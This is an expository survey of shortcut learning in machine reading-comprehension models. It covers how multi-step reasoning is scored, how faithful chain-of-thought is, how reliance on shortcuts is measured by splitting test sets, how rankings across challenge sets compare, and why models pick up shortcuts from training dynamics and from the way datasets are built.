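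Free wording makes triples hard to score. In R4C, which covers 4,588 HotpotQA questions, one crowdworker may write that a place "is in" a state and another that it "is located in" it. Inoue and colleagues therefore collected three reference versions for each question. Their scorer pairs the model's triples with those in a reference, gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1 based on spelling, and chooses the pairing with the highest total c. Then

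precision = c / (number of triples produced)

recall = c / (number of triples in the reference)

Suppose a model writes three triples, the reference has five, and the best pairs have similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8. The total is 1.9, so precision is 1.9/3 = 0.63, recall is 1.9/5 = 0.38, and F1 is about 0.48. The scorer uses the reference that the model's triples match best.

By this measure, triples written by qualified crowdworkers scored an F1 of 69.0 against one reference and 75.6 against three. A simple program scored 55.4 by taking the article title, the main verb and the next phrase from each supporting sentence. The program did not reason about the question, so a model could score fairly high without showing that it understood how the facts fit together.

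2WikiMultiHopQA avoids free wording by taking its triples from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, but names can still differ. The first model tested on the dataset had an F1 of 43.9 for answers and only 14.9 for triples. Even with the best of three people's responses to each question, human F1 was only 78.8 for triples, compared with 91.8 for answers. Ho and colleagues suspect that people often used a different name from the one in Wikidata. The passage also did not match the database in 8 of 100 sampled questions. For example, one triple lists Rakel Dink as having been married to Hrant Dink, but the sentence it came from describes her only as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation.

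Sub-questions are easier to score because each has a short answer. MuSiQue comes with sub-questions because each of its questions was built from single-step ones. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a dataset of 2,780 yes/no questions whose wording does not reveal the steps needed to answer them. Crowdworkers wrote out these steps, and the dataset links each fact-finding step to paragraphs in Wikipedia, though a model normally has to find these paragraphs itself.

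The recorded steps for answering "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" are to compare Aristotle's lifetime with the date of the laptop's invention. A reader who remembers that ancient Greece had no electricity would reach the same answer by equally valid reasoning. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that many strategies can be valid for the same question. A model that fails one of the recorded steps may therefore have reasoned properly in another way.

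Sub-questions also make the task easier by specifying what the model should look up, whereas graphs leave more for the model to do. *STREET* (2023) supplies graphs for 35,800 questions in mathematics, logic puzzles, science and common sense. Each graph shows which statements a reader combines at each step, so a step can have several premises. A model has to produce the graph as well as the answer. According to Ho and colleagues' survey, neither GPT-3 with a few examples in the prompt nor a fine-tuned T5 could do this well. The models may have had trouble writing the graph as well as reasoning.

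The survey leaves open which of these forms is best for measuring shortcuts. Sub-questions seem the most practical for testing whether a model can take a particular step, and triples and graphs for testing whether it can work out the steps itself. But in all three forms, a model may produce the steps separately from its answer. For instance, the 2WikiMultiHopQA model had an added component just for writing triples.

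### Testing language skills

Another kind of internal test checks skills that many questions require, such as understanding negation or working out whom a pronoun refers to. The best known is CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. Ho and colleagues describe an example in which the passage is "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." When asked "Who is not an actor?", the model answered "Mark".

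One would expect this error from a model that looks for the word "actor" and takes the name next to it. The passage is too short for the model to have missed the relevant sentence, but the wording of the question may have caused the error, since reading-comprehension datasets seldom ask who is *not* something. Sugawara and colleagues found, by deleting words such as "not", that a model can score well on SQuAD without handling negation. CheckList therefore shows that the model lacks a skill, but not that it used a shortcut on questions that don't need that skill.

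Wu and colleagues (2021) studied skills involving discourse relations, the connections between statements, such as cause or condition. A reader needs these skills to tell, for example, whether a passage reports that something happened or only what would happen under some condition. They defined seven such skills, including reasoning about explicit conditions and about negative causes. According to the survey, they concluded that SQuAD, SQuAD 2.0 and SWAG are insufficient for testing whether models understand these relations. A high score on these datasets is therefore little evidence of whether a model understands them.

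Dunietz and colleagues (2020) proposed a more systematic approach that uses question templates to cover what a reader should understand from a text. XLNet did worse on these questions in a pilot experiment, but a pilot with one model can't show whether the cause was poor understanding or the unfamiliar questions.

### Does writing out the steps prevent shortcuts?

Current language models often write out their steps before answering, which is known as chain-of-thought. Internal tests try to obtain a record of how a model reached its answer, but the written steps may not be such a record, because the model might not have used them. Even if it did use them, it might have reached them by a shortcut.

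Recent experiments address both possibilities, but most use small models and tasks that have no passage, so they give only indirect evidence about reading comprehension.

The evidence is weakest for explanations that a model writes after its answer. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) gave four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters two-step statements to complete from memory, without a passage. One statement required the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The answer is Sweden, and the linking entity is Ingmar Bergman. The model explained each answer after giving it. Bhan and colleagues then used a tool to translate the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, into words and checked whether the linking entity appeared among them.

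When the models answered correctly, their explanations named the right linking entity in 58–78% of cases, but the tool found it in their hidden states in only 48–65%. Some answers may therefore have come from a direct association, such as one between *Persona* and Sweden, but the tool may also miss an entity that the model used. In the smallest model, the tool found the right entity almost as often when the final answer was wrong (47.4%) as when it was right (48.3%), so finding the entity is weak evidence of how that model reached its answer. The models answered only 7–22% of the questions correctly, so the figures for correct answers cover a small share of the test.

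Steps that come before the answer have more influence. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's steps with ones it had produced for a different question. They compared ordinary written steps with COCONUT, in which the model feeds its hidden states back into itself instead of writing words. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, whose questions come without passages.

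| Model | Written steps, own | Written steps, swapped | Hidden steps, own | Hidden steps, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

Swapping the written steps for those from another question changed 53–75% of the answers, while swapping the hidden steps changed 8–23%. The models were clearly using what they had written, but they may not have followed the argument. The swapped-in steps may end by naming an option, and a model could just copy that letter.

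Most answers also agree with the steps in ordinary use. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) reports a check of the steps that Qwen3-8B wrote for 1,319 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K. The steps were correct for 1,201 problems, and the model gave a wrong final answer to only 33 of these. The steps were wrong for the other 118, but the model still answered 8 of them correctly, so it must have reached those answers in some way that its written steps don't explain, if only by luck. The study's method, which makes the model rely more on its steps when it chooses the final answer, corrected 10 of the 33 errors and didn't make any correct answers wrong.

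Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model would learn a planted shortcut while reasoning in hidden states. They trained LLaMA 3 8B with COCONUT on MMLU questions where the correct answer was C about 75% of the time, then tested it on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the options. Its accuracy fell only slightly, but about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on balanced data.

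Zhang and colleagues supplied a passage in their second test, on HotpotQA. GPT-4o wrote a cue, a text closely related to the answer that did not state it, and they put it before the question. A model trained with such cues was right almost every time when the cue pointed to the correct answer, but it scored 13% without a cue and close to zero when the cue pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without cues scored slightly above 60% in all three conditions.

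Zhang and colleagues attribute this reliance on cues to the hidden steps. Training began with written steps, and after the first pass through the data, about 20% of the errors followed the misleading cue. After the second pass, when hidden steps had begun to replace written ones, nearly all of the errors did. But the model had also seen every cue twice by then, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hidden steps from that of more training. It doesn't show that written steps would have prevented the reliance on cues.

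Models can even find a shortcut in the written steps themselves. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues trained small models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The training text contained every intermediate result but no reading passage.

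In one version, Yang and colleagues arranged the training data so that an intermediate value from deep in the calculation always equalled the final answer. The model scored 100% while the two values matched. When they no longer matched, accuracy fell to 7.0%, and 92.7% of the model's answers were the intermediate value. The model had learned to copy a number from the written steps instead of completing the calculation.

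They planted five other signals, including one based on where the answer appeared in the text. For each of the six signals, models with access to the full chain of steps scored at least 99.7% under training conditions and at most 14.7% once the signal was broken, when 70% to 99% of their answers followed the signal. Models with access only to the current part of the calculation still scored 86.0–99.7% with the signal broken. The signals were artificial and perfectly reliable during training, so these figures don't indicate how often large language models follow such signals.

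A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it took a shortcut. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was given only the answer options and wrote that it picked the car engine because an engine did not belong in a kitchen. If the written steps look sound, a tester still has to change the passage or remove the suspected cue to find out whether the answer depended on those steps.

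## How is reliance on a known shortcut measured, and do different tests agree?

If researchers suspect that a model relies on a particular cue, they can compare its scores on questions where the cue leads to the right answer with its scores on questions where it doesn't. This requires no new text, so it is easy to repeat for many models and several shortcuts. Asking a model about its intermediate steps, by contrast, does not reveal which cue it used.

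### Splitting a test set in two

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, developed this method for SQuAD. One shortcut they measured is to pick an answer that stands close to a word from the question:

1. For every test question, count the words in the passage between the correct answer and the nearest question word.
2. Choose a threshold, here seven words, and divide the questions into two parts.
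3. Score the model on each part and compare the scores.

Suppose a model gets 90% right where the shortcut works and 72% where it doesn't. The difference is 18 points, and the relative drop is

(90 − 72) / 90 = 20%

Mikula and colleagues used the difference in points, while later work with the same method used the relative drop. The choice matters when models differ in overall accuracy. A fall from 45% to 27% is also 18 points, but a relative drop of 40%.

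To allow for chance, Mikula and colleagues repeatedly drew 800 questions at random from each part and found the range that contained 95% of the scores. They subtracted the top of the lower range from the bottom of the higher one. If the ranges were 88–92% and 69–75%, the result would be 13 points, although the midpoints differ by 18. However, they chose the threshold that gave the largest gap, which raises the result.

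A model can narrow the gap in scores between questions the shortcut solves and questions it doesn't by getting worse at the first group. Mikula and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the score on whichever group the model does worse on.

### Is the second part simply harder?

The two parts contain different questions, so a gap in scores between them may have nothing to do with the shortcut. One control is to score people on the same two parts. Mikula and colleagues did this with SQuAD's validation set by scoring the answers of three annotators against each other. They found a considerable gap only when they split the questions by answer length, probably because deciding where a long answer begins and ends is harder. Most models had a similar gap, so their lower scores on long answers are little evidence of a shortcut.

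This control can't account for features, such as rare words, that may make a question harder for a model but not for people. Shortcuts also overlap. An answer close to a question word may also be the only date in the passage, and the split would then attribute the effect of both cues to one. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) separates them by using questions where only one shortcut works, such as those where the answer can be identified by its position but not by its type or the surrounding wording.

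How researchers split the items can even reverse the result. Balepur and colleagues found that large language models scored much higher on multiple-choice items that models could also answer from the options alone. But accuracy was slightly lower on the items that *BenchMarker* flags, which exclude those whose question the models could guess, than on the rest. The gap in the first comparison may therefore have come from items that were easy or whose questions were easy to guess.

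### Five shortcuts in ten models

Researchers often judge a model's robustness by its scores on out-of-distribution tests. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, asked whether such scores indicate how much a model relies on shortcuts. They compared ten models trained on SQuAD. They trained five themselves and chose the other five from the thirty most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

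Five shortcuts were measured by splitting SQuAD's validation set. The table gives the smallest and largest relative drop in exact match among the ten models, after the allowance for chance.

| Shortcut | What the model assumes about the answer | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Question-word distance | It is close to a word from the question | 4.1–11.6% |
| Entity match | It contains the first entity of the type the question asks for | 1.1–3.7% |
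| Keyword match | It shares rare words with the question | 0.2–3.6% |
| Shared words | It contains words from the question | 0.1–1.5% |
| Answer length | It has a particular number of words | 10.2–16.8% |

Answer length has the largest drops, but it is also the feature that made questions harder for people, so the drops for question-word distance are better evidence of a shortcut. BERT-base had the largest drop for that feature, at 11.6%, and a large ELECTRA model had a drop of 5.0%. The definition of shared words is less clear, because Mikula and colleagues' original measure counts the words that a question shares with the whole passage.

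Štefánik and colleagues then ranked the models on each shortcut, from the smallest drop to the largest, and averaged each model's ranks. This gives every shortcut equal weight, so differences between models of a fraction of a percentage point on the shared-words shortcut count as much as far larger differences on the question-word distance shortcut.

### Do the rankings agree?

To compare this ranking with the models' ranking on each dataset, Štefánik and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It takes every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

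τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

The value is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Ten models make 45 pairs. In the TriviaQA ranking, 40 pairs are in the same order as in the shortcut ranking, 4 are in the opposite order and one is tied. That gives (40 − 4)/45 = 0.80, or 0.81 with a small correction for the tie. The same calculation on the published ranks gives the other rows.

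| Dataset used as the test | Same order | Opposite order | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 40 | 4 | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 39 | 5 | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 38 | 5 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD's own validation set | 37 | 6 | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 27 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 24 | 20 | 0.09 |

The first four rows are too close to rank, because TriviaQA and SQuAD differ by only two or three pairs. Part of the agreement with SQuAD also comes from the shortcut measure itself, which uses the same validation questions. A model that answers nearly all of them correctly can't have a large drop.

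Natural Questions, by contrast, did little better than chance for each pair. A large T5 model came first on both Natural Questions and NewsQA, but its average drop was 4.7%, compared with 3.6% for the large ELECTRA model. The top model on a dataset may therefore not have the smallest average drop, even if the dataset agrees well overall.

Štefánik and colleagues suspect that Natural Questions and SearchQA partly test whether a model can handle their unusual formats. SearchQA's passages have markers between sections, and Natural Questions' passages include references. This explanation is plausible, but they did not remove the markers and references to check it.

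### Datasets with the same shortcuts

A high score on a second dataset is weak evidence against a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. To find out whether it does, Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each of six datasets and measured its average drop on the same SQuAD questions. The drop was 3.2% after training on SQuAD, 15.3% after TriviaQA, 16.2% after SearchQA, and about 3% after each of the other three. A model can evidently learn SQuAD's shortcuts from other datasets.

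The relative drop may exaggerate the difference. A model trained on TriviaQA probably gets fewer SQuAD questions right, so the same gap in points is a larger percentage of its score. But Mikula and colleagues, who measured the gap in points, also found that training on TriviaQA increased reliance on every shortcut they had identified in SQuAD.

TriviaQA was therefore the best test of the six and one of the two worst training sets. This is surprising because models that use shortcuts should score well on a dataset full of them, which would make it a poor way to rank models. TriviaQA may separate generally strong models from weak ones without testing shortcuts in particular. BERT-base, for example, came last on both TriviaQA and the shortcut ranking. Natural Questions showed the opposite pattern, with a small drop after training but almost no value as a test of shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues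 looked at dataset size, passage length and format, but found no reliable explanation for the differences between training sets.

Benchmarks can also agree closely with one another without testing much reading. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, trained and tested 20 types of model separately on each of 32 benchmarks. The models' rankings on SQuAD and Natural Questions had a τ of 0.84. This is compatible with the 0.09 that Štefánik and colleagues found, because Liu and colleagues retrained the models for each benchmark and compared ordinary scores rather than reliance on shortcuts.

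Liu and colleagues also built an artificial benchmark with no linguistic structure or complex reasoning. Older models, which had no pre-training, still ranked much the same on it as on human-written benchmarks. Rankings on their artificial benchmarks matched those on the human-written ones only when the artificial benchmarks tested something that also helps on the human-written ones, such as detecting shared wording. Two benchmarks can therefore rank models alike just because word matching helps on both.

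Some benchmarks rank large language models similarly too. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a τ of 0.85 between DROP and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But the form of the answer can change a ranking. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own model rankings with those from HELM, a public collection of test results, on the same benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.25 on the four benchmarks that required a freely written answer to match a label exactly, and 0.74 on the other ten. The likely cause is that HELM's prompts included solved examples, which show a model how to format its answer. A low correlation between two tests may therefore have nothing to do with shortcuts.

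### New passages, same instructions

Datasets such as SQuAD and TriviaQA differ in many ways, which makes a drop in a model's score between them hard to explain. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) changed only the source of the passages. The researchers repeated SQuAD's procedure, with nearly the same instructions to crowdworkers, on new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions. For comparison, they also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 others.

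| New test set | Average drop in F1, models | Drop in F1, people |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The Wikipedia result rules out the explanation that models score high on SQuAD because years of competition fitted them to one set of test questions. The Amazon result shows that a model can match human readers on SQuAD and still do worse than them on other text. XLNet and the human readers both had an F1 of 95.1 on SQuAD, but on the Amazon questions XLNet scored 81.7 and the human readers 92.1.

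Miller and colleagues also checked whether the new questions were harder in some obvious way. On Reddit, differences in answer types would account for only 2 to 3 of the 14 points, and differences in sentence structure for about 2. Differences in the kind of reasoning required explained almost none of them.

The drops also don't identify a shortcut, because the models may have had trouble with informal language. The crowdworkers wrote questions in the same way as before, so cues from the writing process, such as questions that paraphrase a sentence in the passage, were probably still there.

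The new sets also measure something different from AddSent, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage. SQuAD scores explained between 89% and 99% of the variation in models' scores on the four new sets, but only 73% on AddSent. Models with similar SQuAD scores thus differed more on misleading sentences than on new kinds of text.

### The shortage of shared challenge sets

Different tests can rank the same models differently, so it matters whether researchers use the same ones. Ho and colleagues list 13 major studies of methods for reducing shortcuts in reading comprehension. Five used Adversarial SQuAD, four used a custom test, and the other four each used a different test. Someone choosing between two of these methods will often find that they weren't evaluated on the same test.

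Ho and colleagues call this a lack of public challenge sets, but their own survey includes AdvRACE, the contrast sets, AdversarialQA and Miller and colleagues' four test sets. The larger problem seems to be that few researchers adopted them. Reliance on Adversarial SQuAD is a weakness even where it allows comparisons, because that dataset tests mainly for shortcuts based on shared wording and answer type, and only on SQuAD. Scores on ordinary datasets can't replace challenge sets, because Mikula and colleagues found that some training methods raised those scores while increasing reliance on the targeted shortcut.

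More tests have appeared since the survey, including NoLiMa for shared wording in long texts, and CRiT-QA and REALHOP for multi-hop questions. ShortcutQA comes closest to what Ho and colleagues asked for. In *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023) created it by having GPT-4 edit passages from SQuAD and NewsQA. GPT-4 added a distracting sentence, put more words between the answer and the nearest question word, and removed shared wording near the answer. At most steps it wrote several versions, and a program kept the one that most misled GPT-3.5. The researchers then discarded edits that changed the meaning, which left 490 of 600 examples.

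They also included a control for difficulty, in which GPT-4 extended the passage and rephrased the answer sentence without aiming at any shortcut.

| Version of the SQuAD passages | GPT-4, F1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4 |
| Edited without aiming at a shortcut | 79.2 |
| ShortcutQA | 69.8 |

Nearly half of the 17.6-point drop thus came from editing of any kind. The other 9.4 points are better evidence of shortcuts, though some of them may come from keeping the most misleading version at each step.

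ShortcutQA also shows why exact match is a poor metric for chat models. On the original SQuAD passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an exact match score of 10.9%, although 81.7% of its responses contained the reference answer. Splitting a test set by such a model's exact match results may therefore measure how the model phrases its answers.

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used later Wikipedia revisions that preserved the answer to build test sets for nine datasets. Sixteen older models, including BERT and RoBERTa, lost at most about 1.5% of their overall F1 on the two SQuAD datasets. The researchers also collected cases where an edit made at least one of these models fail. The sentence with the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of these cases, compared with 71.5% of the cases where every model still succeeded. The kind of edit, such as a correction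 or an added detail, made no clear difference.

Wu and colleagues turned such failures into two SQuAD challenge sets, and large language models also struggled with them. These sets are more natural than ShortcutQA, but they don't identify the cue behind an error. Levy and colleagues tested models from 2023, and Wu and colleagues tested models available by early 2025, so neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

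## Why do models learn shortcuts?

On most benchmark questions, a shortcut gives the same answer as the intended reasoning, and training rewards correct answers regardless of how the model found them. Whether a model learns to rely on the shortcut therefore depends largely on which solution it learns first and how many training questions the shortcut gets wrong.

### Two versions of the same question

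*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned SQuAD questions into pairs. A model can solve one version in each pair with a shortcut, but must recognise a paraphrase to solve the harder version. In one pair, the question is "When did Luther graduate?"

| Version | Passage | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | He received his master's degree in 1506. | The word "when" and the only date |
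| Harder | In 1501, he entered the University of Erfurt. He received his master's degree in 1506. | The knowledge that receiving a degree means graduating |

This pair comes from the first of two datasets, which has 7,072 pairs and tests the answer-type shortcut. The researchers reworded questions by machine-translating them into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They kept a reworded question only if it shared at most 25% of its content words with the answer sentence. For the shortcut version, they deleted the other sentences that contained a name, date or place of the right type.

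The second dataset has 8,514 pairs and tests word matching. This time, the answer sentence is reworded instead of the question. The harder passage contains only the reworded sentence, while the shortcut passage also contains the original, which shares at least 75% of the question's content words. In a hand-checked sample, 30 of the 36 answerable harder questions required understanding the paraphrase.

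Lai and colleagues then trained BiDAF and BERT on mixtures in which the share of shortcut versions ranged from 0% to 90%. As the share rose, both models did substantially worse on harder test questions in both datasets. On the first dataset, BiDAF's F1 on harder questions fell from 69 to 55, while its score on shortcut questions stayed fairly steady. When shortcut versions made up more than 70% of the training questions, BiDAF could no longer identify which of the two dates was the date of Luther's graduation.

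The shortcut may not explain the entire 14-point drop. The size of the training set was fixed, so raising the shortcut share to 90% also cut the number of harder questions to a tenth. Adding shortcut questions to a fixed number of harder ones would separate the two effects. However, the shortcut versions contained the same paraphrases, and BiDAF evidently learned less from the paraphrases when it could answer without them.

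A cue can be worth learning even if it only narrows the choice of answers. Both models did much better on the shortcut test questions in the first dataset, even when trained with no shortcut versions. Lai and colleagues suspected the models were picking at random among the candidates of the right type, which always works when there is only one. They replaced names, dates and places with random ones, so the answer to a "who" question might be "America". After training on harder questions altered in this way, the models did about equally well on the shortcut and harder versions.

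### Which solution comes first

Lai and colleagues also tracked scores during training. When 90% of the training questions were shortcut questions, BiDAF's score on shortcut questions in the first dataset rose quickly in the first 300 steps, then stayed at about 85. Its score on harder questions barely changed over the next 800 steps. When only 10% were shortcut questions, BiDAF still improved faster on the shortcut versions at first, and the gap between its scores on shortcut and harder questions peaked at 27 points. The gap then narrowed to 24 points as the score on harder questions passed 60.

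To compare the difficulty of the two versions, they trained BERT on each separately and measured how well it fitted the training questions. They also hid part of BERT's last layer to see how many of its units (the numbers used to choose an answer) each version required. The table gives the results for the first dataset.

| Measure | Shortcut versions | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps to reach an F1 of 90 | 250 | 350 |
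| Units needed to reach an F1 of 91 | 96 | 384 |

The second row does not show that a smaller network could learn the shortcut, because the rest of BERT kept its full size. The shortcut passages were also shorter and had fewer possible answers, so they may have been easier to fit with any method.

Some shortcuts are easier to learn than others. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that several shortcuts could solve, then tested them on questions that only one could solve. On SQuAD and Natural Questions, both models relied most on the answer being in the first sentence, ahead of word matching and answer type. On RACE, they came to rely more on whether an option contained "and", the word most strongly associated with correct options, than on whether it shared wording with the passage.

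Early in training on RACE, however, shared wording influenced the models more than the word "and" did. This is probably because these models can compare words from the start but need hundreds of steps to learn that "and" often marks the right option in this dataset.

The same study measured how easy each shortcut is to learn by giving a model the training data in portions. Before seeing the answers in each new portion, the model predicts them, and the total cost is

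L = Σ −log₂ p(correct answer)

Learning speed can be measured by adding up bits for the correct answers, with a lower total meaning faster learning. A correct answer adds 2 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/4, and 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2. For BERT on RACE, the total was 520 bits for questions that could be solved only from the telltale word and 4,160 bits for those that could be solved only from shared wording. On SQuAD, position had the lowest total for BERT, but word matching had the lowest for RoBERTa. The two models have the same architecture, so which shortcut is easiest to learn also depends on pre-training.

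### Does an early shortcut block later learning?

In training, each example changes the model in proportion to its remaining error. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer, the push on that answer's score is 1 − p. Suppose a shortcut solves 90 of 100 training questions:

| Stage | p on the 90 | Total push from the 90 | p on the other 10 | Total push from the 10 |
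|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 45 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Shortcut learned | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

The 90 questions could also have taught the model to recognise paraphrases, but they have almost no effect once it has learned the shortcut. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In one of its experiments, a network learned to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which the dogs were brighter than the cats. The network learned to use brightness, which kept it from learning the other features.

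*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that the effect occurs in a simplified case, with two classes, two features whose learning is linked, and a network whose output is a linear function of its parameters. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening the first feature therefore weakens the network's response to the second. Similar effects appeared in experiments with ordinary networks, but for reading comprehension the explanation is still a conjecture, and Lai and colleagues present it as one. Their training curves fit the explanation, but they did not measure the gradients.

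The example above also suggests how a model might escape a shortcut. Once it has learned the shortcut, the ten remaining questions supply about 90% of the total push. Chou and Hoang (2026) found in *When Data Imbalance Helps* that this can be enough for a model to escape. They trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. This fails for 4, 7, 18, 2 and 6, because their sum is odd but the largest number is even. The table shows how many of 30 runs reached 100% accuracy on examples where the shortcut always fails.

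| Training examples the shortcut solves | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

More shortcut examples kept the smaller model reliant on the shortcut but helped the larger one. With 90% shortcut examples, the examples that the shortcut got wrong produced much stronger gradients than the others in both models, so strong gradients from those examples were not enough on their own to prevent reliance on the shortcut.

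Chou and Hoang's result disproves the general claim that more shortcut examples always make the intended rule harder to learn. But it may not apply to reading comprehension, because they trained for 15,000 passes through the data, while Lai and colleagues trained BERT for three. Chou and Hoang also counted runs as successful even if the success was temporary. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, 15 of 21 successful runs later fell back towards the shortcut.

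### Training texts and the timing of shortcuts

The statistics of the training texts can determine how long a model keeps a shortcut. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained transformers with 26 million parameters on texts in an artificial language. A text might state three times that a box is red, then once that it is blue, and finally ask for its colour. The correct answer is always the value stated last.

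Where learning was slow, models first copied the value at a fixed distance from the end and ignored the question. If the latest value could be at three different distances, this shortcut was right a third of the time, and the models' accuracy levelled off at almost exactly that rate. Later they switched abruptly to looking up the item in the question. The switch came sooner when the texts repeated the outdated value more often:

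| Repetitions of the outdated value | Average step of the switch |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4,220–6,100 |
| 5 | 1,740–2,660 |
| 8 | 740–1,180 |
| 12 or 16 | About 400 |

The ranges cover runs from different random starts. Texts with more repetitions also mentioned fewer other items, which may have contributed to the earlier switch.

The texts did not determine which rule replaced the shortcut, because the latest value was also always the rarest. A model could follow either property and answer every training question correctly. All 75 models reached at least 99.9% accuracy. Liao and Liang then edited the texts so that the latest value was no longer the rarest. In one setting, three models that differed only in their random start responded as if they were following rarity on 10%, 48% and 98% of texts.

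The variety of the training data also affects what a model learns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) trained transformers on symbol sequences generated by different random processes. The number of processes determined whether a network memorised them or learned a method that worked on new ones. Among the networks that generalised, there was a sharp transition from using how often each symbol occurred to using which symbol followed which. Like Liao and Liang's texts, these sequences are far simpler than natural language.

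### How dataset makers create the cues

Many cues come from the way people write questions. SQuAD's crowdworkers reused much of the wording of the paragraph in front of them, even though Rajpurkar and colleagues reminded them not to. For *TyDi QA* (2020), a question-answering dataset in 11 languages, people read a short text and wrote questions that it did not answer. The dataset leaves out these prompts, so its questions often share less wording with the text that contains the answer. However, many of the questions have no answer in the article supplied, including about half of those in English.

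Crowdworkers also copy the examples in their instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra et al., 2022) compared the instructions for 14 datasets with the questions workers wrote. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one dominant pattern, as did about 60% of the collected questions. In DROP, 70% of the instruction examples and 62.5% of the questions asked how many field goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns there were. When the researchers collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing workers any examples, the dominant pattern became much less common.

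A repeated question form can let a model do well with a narrow skill, even if the form does not give away the answer. NumNet+ trained only on DROP questions with the common pattern scored 75.7 F1 on test questions of that kind and 31.8 on the others. After training on all of DROP, it scored 76.0 on the common pattern and 78.9 on the others, so the pattern was harmful only when the training data contained nothing else.

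Wrong answers can also introduce cues, as HotpotQA's weak distractors did. For *QASC* (2019), a multiple-choice science dataset, workers had to write wrong options that fooled at least one of two models, and the instructions suggested using words associated with the question. Such options make word association less useful as a shortcut, but they could create a new cue if they are more closely associated with the question than the right answer is.

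Any of these cues can be avoided. In *QuALITY* (2021), a multiple-choice dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage gives 26.6% accuracy, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Questions written by language models also contain patterns that models can learn as shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions about a passage put the correct answer in some positions more often than others. Larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a relatively strong bias. Shuffling the options would remove this cue, but not any differences in wording between right and wrong options.

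### Do larger models and broader pre-training help?

Larger models rely less on shared wording. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) tested this with 365 questions based on SQuAD 2.0, reworded to share many words with the passage. About half have no answer in the passage, so a model that treats shared wording as a sign of an answer will get those questions wrong. The table shows how accurately ELECTRA judged whether the questions had an answer.

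| Model | Has an answer | Has no answer | Gap | Gap after longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-base | 90.8 | 53.7 | 37.1 | 35.9 |
| ELECTRA-large | 89.5 | 71.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 |

The large model was also about 7 points better on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions, so some of its advantage probably comes from reading better in general. Training for six passes through the data instead of one barely changed the gap, but on natural language inference the same extra training reduced BERT-base's gap from 93.7 to 18.5 points. A model may therefore stop relying on an early shortcut on one task and keep using it on another.

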